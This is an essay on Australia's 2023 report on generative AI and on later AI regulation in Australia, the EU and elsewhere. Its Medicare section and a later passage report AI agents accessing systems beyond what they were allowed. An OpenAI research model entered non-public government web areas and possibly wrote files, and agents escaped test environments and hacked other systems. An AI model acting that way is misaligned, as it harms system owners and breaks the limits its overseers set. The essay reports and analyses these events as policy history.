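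There was also a good case for the report's focus on present harms. Its job was to summarise evidence, and in March 2023 there was little evidence for catastrophe. The institute itself described the evidence that models might escape human control as "theoretical". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Bell and colleagues cite, described early tests in which the model could not gather resources and copy itself without help. Meanwhile, people were already losing money to scams, which Australia had laws and regulators that could deal with. It had very little power over how a company in San Francisco trained its models.

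But this argument justifies giving extreme risks less space, not leaving out the substance. The brief extended to 2033, and one paragraph could have covered what the tests had found and which results would be alarming. Signs of agents were also available. Eloundou and colleagues cite work from 2022 onwards on models controlling search engines and other software, and suggest that LLMs might one day do any task people usually do at a computer.

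The two sides overlapped. Weatherall and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino contributed to both the 2023 report and the institute's submission. For risks from particular uses, the institute referred the government to a submission from the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, which Weatherall led. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper* (Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues, 2023) also lists Burgess and Thomas among the contributors. Everyone involved agreed that existing law should handle most everyday uses, but they differed on whether it would be enough for the most capable models.

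The question has stayed open. In September 2025 the Gradient Institute (2025) told the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, that it was applying conventional rules to an unconventional technology. In a survey described in The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, between 78% and 93% of experts, depending on the risk, rated the government's measures inadequate. These ratings are opinions, and people who study a danger tend to want more done about it. Still, the article identifies a practical gap: Australia has one regulator for AI in medical devices and another for AI in aircraft, but none responsible for general-purpose AI.

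### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into parts of a government website that were not meant to be public. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the responsible agency, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese, who chairs the Council that commissioned the 2023 report, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the delay.

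OpenAI says the model reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) notes that investigators were still examining that claim when he made it, and that OpenAI's published account did not confirm it. Neither side has found evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records. Hollingworth also reported that three other government systems might have been compromised.

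The breach is hard to place in the report's scheme. The model hadn't produced a false or biased answer, and looking up health statistics is a very low-risk use. A regulator who judged AI by its purpose would have allowed it. The breach resulted from the model's capabilities and how it carried out the task, and to that extent the Gradient Institute was right that rules about uses leave a gap.

But it doesn't confirm the rest of the institute's case. McCalman and colleagues mainly worried about criminals using models for cyberattacks and about models deceiving the people in charge of them. In this case, as far as public accounts show, nobody asked for an attack. Their proposed safety check before release might not have helped either. EconoTimes calls the system a "research model", and if OpenAI had not yet released it, only rules covering development and internal use would have applied in time.

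People who prefer to focus on present harms can fairly reply that the damage was small, and Albanese himself called the direct effects minor. The remedies are also familiar, since the government could secure the website properly and require companies to report breaches quickly. But a small, unintended breach doesn't show how bad a breach could be, because the same abilities could be used against a system holding patient records. The breach is much better evidence that agents belonged in a report looking five years ahead than that AI threatens human survival.

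OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI. When Weatherall warned in mid-July about agents "that we don’t yet have controls for", the breach was almost four weeks old and OpenAI had not yet told the government.

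## What the report said about regulation, and what governments did next

The second question in the brief was what other advanced economies had done since ChatGPT's launch. Bell and colleagues sorted countries into two groups. The European Union, China and Indonesia were taking binding action, and Canada was moving that way. The United States, Singapore and Thailand relied on self-regulation and voluntary standards, known as soft law. Britain fitted neither group because its government had promised a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, but had not yet published it. The White Paper came out on 29 March 2023, the day Bell presented the findings to the Council.

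The two groups were a reasonable rough classification, but they mixed laws at very different stages. China already had rules in force on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media such as deepfakes. The EU had only a draft, which became law 16 months later, and Canada had a draft that never became law.

A binding law can also demand very little. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) note in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have new AI laws, and that governments in the region are legislating mainly to give themselves powers they can use later. Japan's law has no penalties. A company in a country with only voluntary AI standards must still obey laws on fraud, privacy and discrimination.

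| | Report's account, March 2023 | What followed | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding act in draft; general-purpose models might fall outside it | Act in force from August 2024, with duties for general-purpose models | Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026; rules on high-risk uses are behind schedule |
| China | Binding rules | Interim rules on generative AI (2023); compulsory labels on AI-made content (2025) | Separate binding rules for different kinds of AI |
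| Canada | Moving towards binding law | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 | The proposed act is dead; privacy and other general laws apply |
| US | Self-regulation and voluntary standards | 2023 executive order made some developers share safety tests; revoked in January 2025 | No comprehensive federal law as of March 2026; some state laws |
| UK | White Paper awaited | White Paper left AI to existing regulators; a new government promised a bill in July 2024 | No comprehensive law as of March 2026 |
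| Singapore | Voluntary standards | Further guidance on generative AI (2024) and agents (2026) | Still mainly voluntary |

Bell and colleagues also gave examples of governments investing in AI. Four governments that disagreed about regulation made similar investments, paying for computing power that universities and small companies could not easily afford. A Senate inquiry's survey of foreign policy, in *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), lists a British cluster of powerful computers for researchers, an American pilot scheme with a similar purpose, European supercomputer time for start-ups and a Canadian package for computing and AI adoption.

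### Europe and general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, set duties according to a system's purpose, and software for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk. A large language model has no single purpose, so a company that built a recruitment tool on one would have had duties under the draft, but the model's developer might have had none. Bell and colleagues warned that general-purpose models might fall outside the Act. That was a reasonable reading in March 2023, although the EU's national governments had proposed some rules for such systems in December 2022.

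In December 2023, European lawmakers agreed on dedicated rules for general-purpose models and a European AI Office to supervise them, as the Australian Government noted a month later. Under the final AI Act, developers must document how they built a model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties are lighter for models that anyone can download and modify.

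Developers of models that could pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3. This threshold will become less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing, but the Commission can also designate models below it.

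The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

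The Act's research exemption may be another gap. Some lawyers argue that it covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the law might not apply to a research model, such as the one that got into the Medicare website, until its developer releases it.

Europe has had more trouble with the older part of its plan, the rules for high-risk uses. Bello y Villarino and Fraser describe it as struggling to implement them, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. As a result, the rules that Bell and colleagues doubted the Act would include became enforceable before much of the high-risk section, which they could assume it would include.

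### Australia's answer in January 2024

Bell and colleagues found that Australia regulated AI mostly through voluntary rules and technology-neutral laws, which apply whatever tool someone uses. For example, a shop that misleads its customers breaks consumer law whether an employee or a chatbot wrote the advertisement. But almost no law required an organisation to assess the risks of an AI system before using it. The eight national AI ethics principles of 2019, which included fairness, privacy and the ability to contest a decision, carried no penalty for companies that ignored them.

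The government agreed with much of this assessment in its interim response to the consultation, published on 17 January 2024. It said existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harms from AI. It promised to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings, where harm can be hard to reverse, and to leave low-risk uses largely alone. In the meantime, it would develop a voluntary safety standard, talk to industry about labelling AI-made material and appoint a temporary group of expert advisers.

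The interim response is also the clearest documented use of the report. Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response*, says the government cited the report when discussing AI's opportunities. Campbell was writing for the research centre where Burgess and Thomas were directors, and the centre had an interest in publicising the citation. The examples in that passage are analysing medical images, improving engineering designs and forecasting natural emergencies, all of which AI did before ChatGPT. The citation therefore supports a general point about AI's benefits and is not evidence that the report persuaded the government to regulate.

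The response's list of risks is a more suggestive clue that the government drew on the report. Bell and colleagues had sorted risks into three groups: technical, contextual and social, and systemic. The government listed technical, contextual and systemic risks, then added opaque systems and unforeseen dangers. It used "contextual" in its opening list but "domain-specific" in the heading below, possibly because an editor changed the term in only one place.

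But the government attributed these categories to the submissions it had received, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources later gave the same account. Similar lists were common. The Law Council, which represents Australian lawyers, told the Senate inquiry that AI's risks could be divided into technical, societal and existential ones. The resemblance doesn't prove that officials borrowed from the report, though they may well have.

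The influence of the report's contributors is easier to trace through another document, a submission that Weatherall had led for the same centre. The government based its diagram of harms at each stage of an AI system's life on that submission, which, unlike the report, could make recommendations. In *Australian Government's interim AI response a sensible first step* (2024), the Australian Academy of Science also said it was pleased that the government had built on the research sector's advice. The academy had contributed to the report, and its statement is too broad to link any particular policy to the report.

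### Ten guardrails and three kinds of law

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The department called the existing system "not fit for purpose" and proposed ten guardrails, or legal duties, for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI, covering testing, transparency and accountability. One would have required a process for identifying and reducing risks, the duty Bell and colleagues had found to be almost absent. The department also wanted its definition of high risk to include general-purpose models, which would have avoided the gap in the EU's first draft.

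The department offered three ways to make the guardrails law. Parliament could add them to the existing laws for each field, such as hiring, medicine and finance. It could instead define them once in a framework law and amend existing laws so that current regulators could enforce them. Or it could pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

The department said it took advice from the temporary expert group, earlier consultations, and discussions with industry, academics, the community and other agencies. The 2023 report had provided background for one of those consultations, so it influenced the design of the guardrails at most indirectly.

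Many businesses and some public bodies preferred to start with existing law. SBS, a public broadcaster, told the Senate inquiry that a separate AI Act would duplicate rules that already applied. The Financial Services Council, an industry group, objected to extra "red tape" in sectors that already had their own regulation. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, pointed out that discrimination law already covers new technology. She wanted the government to adapt such laws where it could, then write specific rules for any gaps.

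Trade is another argument for this approach. The Productivity Commission had advised against rules stricter than other countries' or inconsistent with them, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors. Australia imports most of its AI, and foreign suppliers might not sell to a small market with unusual rules.

Supporters of new law answered that a right is of little use to someone who can't exercise it. If software unfairly rejects a woman for a job, she may never learn that software made the decision, or why. The department gave a related reason in its proposals paper. Many laws assume that a human acts and decides, so they leave it unclear what an AI system's developer or user is responsible for. The Human Rights Law Centre, an advocacy group, asked the inquiry for a law modelled on the EU's, mainly because the EU's law requires developers to keep detailed records.

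Some of this side's best evidence came from the senators' questions to technology companies. They asked Google which of 28 listed products had supplied user data for training AI. Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data and referred them to its privacy policy. Meta confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but didn't answer whether it had also used private messages from WhatsApp and Messenger. A rejected job applicant has little chance of getting answers that a parliamentary committee couldn't get.

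Both sides accepted that existing law had gaps, and disagreed mostly about whether the gaps were specific to each law or common to all of them. Amending each law is better if copyright law has one problem and medical law another. But if it is hard under every law to establish who is responsible for a system that acts partly on its own, Parliament would have to solve the same problem in each one. The committee's final report, in November 2024, recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy.

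### The return to existing law

The Australian Government instead pointed to the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 in its reply to the inquiry, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). The plan's three goals were to attract investment and build infrastructure, to spread the benefits of AI, and to keep Australians safe. For safety, it relied mainly on existing law and dropped the ten mandatory guardrails.

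Ministers remained open to changing existing law. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, lists reviews of how copyright, healthcare and medical device law apply to AI. The government had also refused to create a copyright exception that would let developers mine protected works without permission, a decision that did not require an AI Act.

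Bello y Villarino, who had contributed to the 2023 report, and Fraser counted at least 21 compulsory or nearly compulsory federal and state policies on AI use within government alone. They found almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law, so businesses had few rulings to help them work out their obligations. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, had praised "regulatory certainty" as an insurance policy. Bello y Villarino and Fraser argued that the government was not providing it because so many reforms had stalled.

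They also cited the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed decades ago that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries depend on the technology and change is expensive. Supporters of existing law can use the same argument, since rules written too early may address the wrong harm. The 2024 guardrails, however, rely heavily on testing and risk assessment, which can reveal harms that nobody has predicted.

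The government also abandoned its plan for a permanent body of AI experts, which it had funded in the 2024–25 budget to continue the temporary group's work. Walsh, one of the 2023 report's reviewers, responded that young Australians risked being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". Without the body, ministers were more likely to need advice in a hurry again, as they had in February 2023.

The Australian government created an AI Safety Institute. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, by Ayres and Charlton, gave it the job of evaluating new AI capabilities and sharing information about risks. It was still recruiting in March 2026. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, reports that by July it had begun testing the most advanced systems and had finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of several agents acting together. This work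 gave the government technical knowledge it had lacked in 2023, but the institute's testing can't by itself make a company fix or withdraw a model.

### After the Medicare breach

The government's return to regulation began before the Medicare breach. Albanese gave a speech on AI guardrails in mid-July 2026, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026), about eight weeks before OpenAI told the government what its model had done. The following week, ministers promised a digital duty of care, a legal obligation on AI companies to build in safety and address likely harms. They also promised a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies and further work on privacy and consumer law.

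The government broadened and toughened those plans in response to the breach. On 10 November it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator would be able to penalise companies that broke mandatory safety and security rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. An earlier Straits Times article, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), had suggested that new laws would start in 2027.

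Existing law was not enough to deal with the case. Australia's compulsory scheme for reporting data breaches covers personal information, which the model is not known to have accessed. The main federal offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have asked for a break-in. The department had warned in 2024 about laws that presume a human actor, and the case made this a practical problem. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

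Federal agencies recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, and the government accepted all 18 of their recommendations. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Because the proposed offence depends on who developed the model, it could apply even before the model is released. Courts would have to decide what steps are reasonable, and Australian authorities would have to enforce the law against companies based mostly in California.

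They would also need skilled staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents. Its members would benefit from the hiring, but the question is fair because the government had recently abandoned its expert advisory body.
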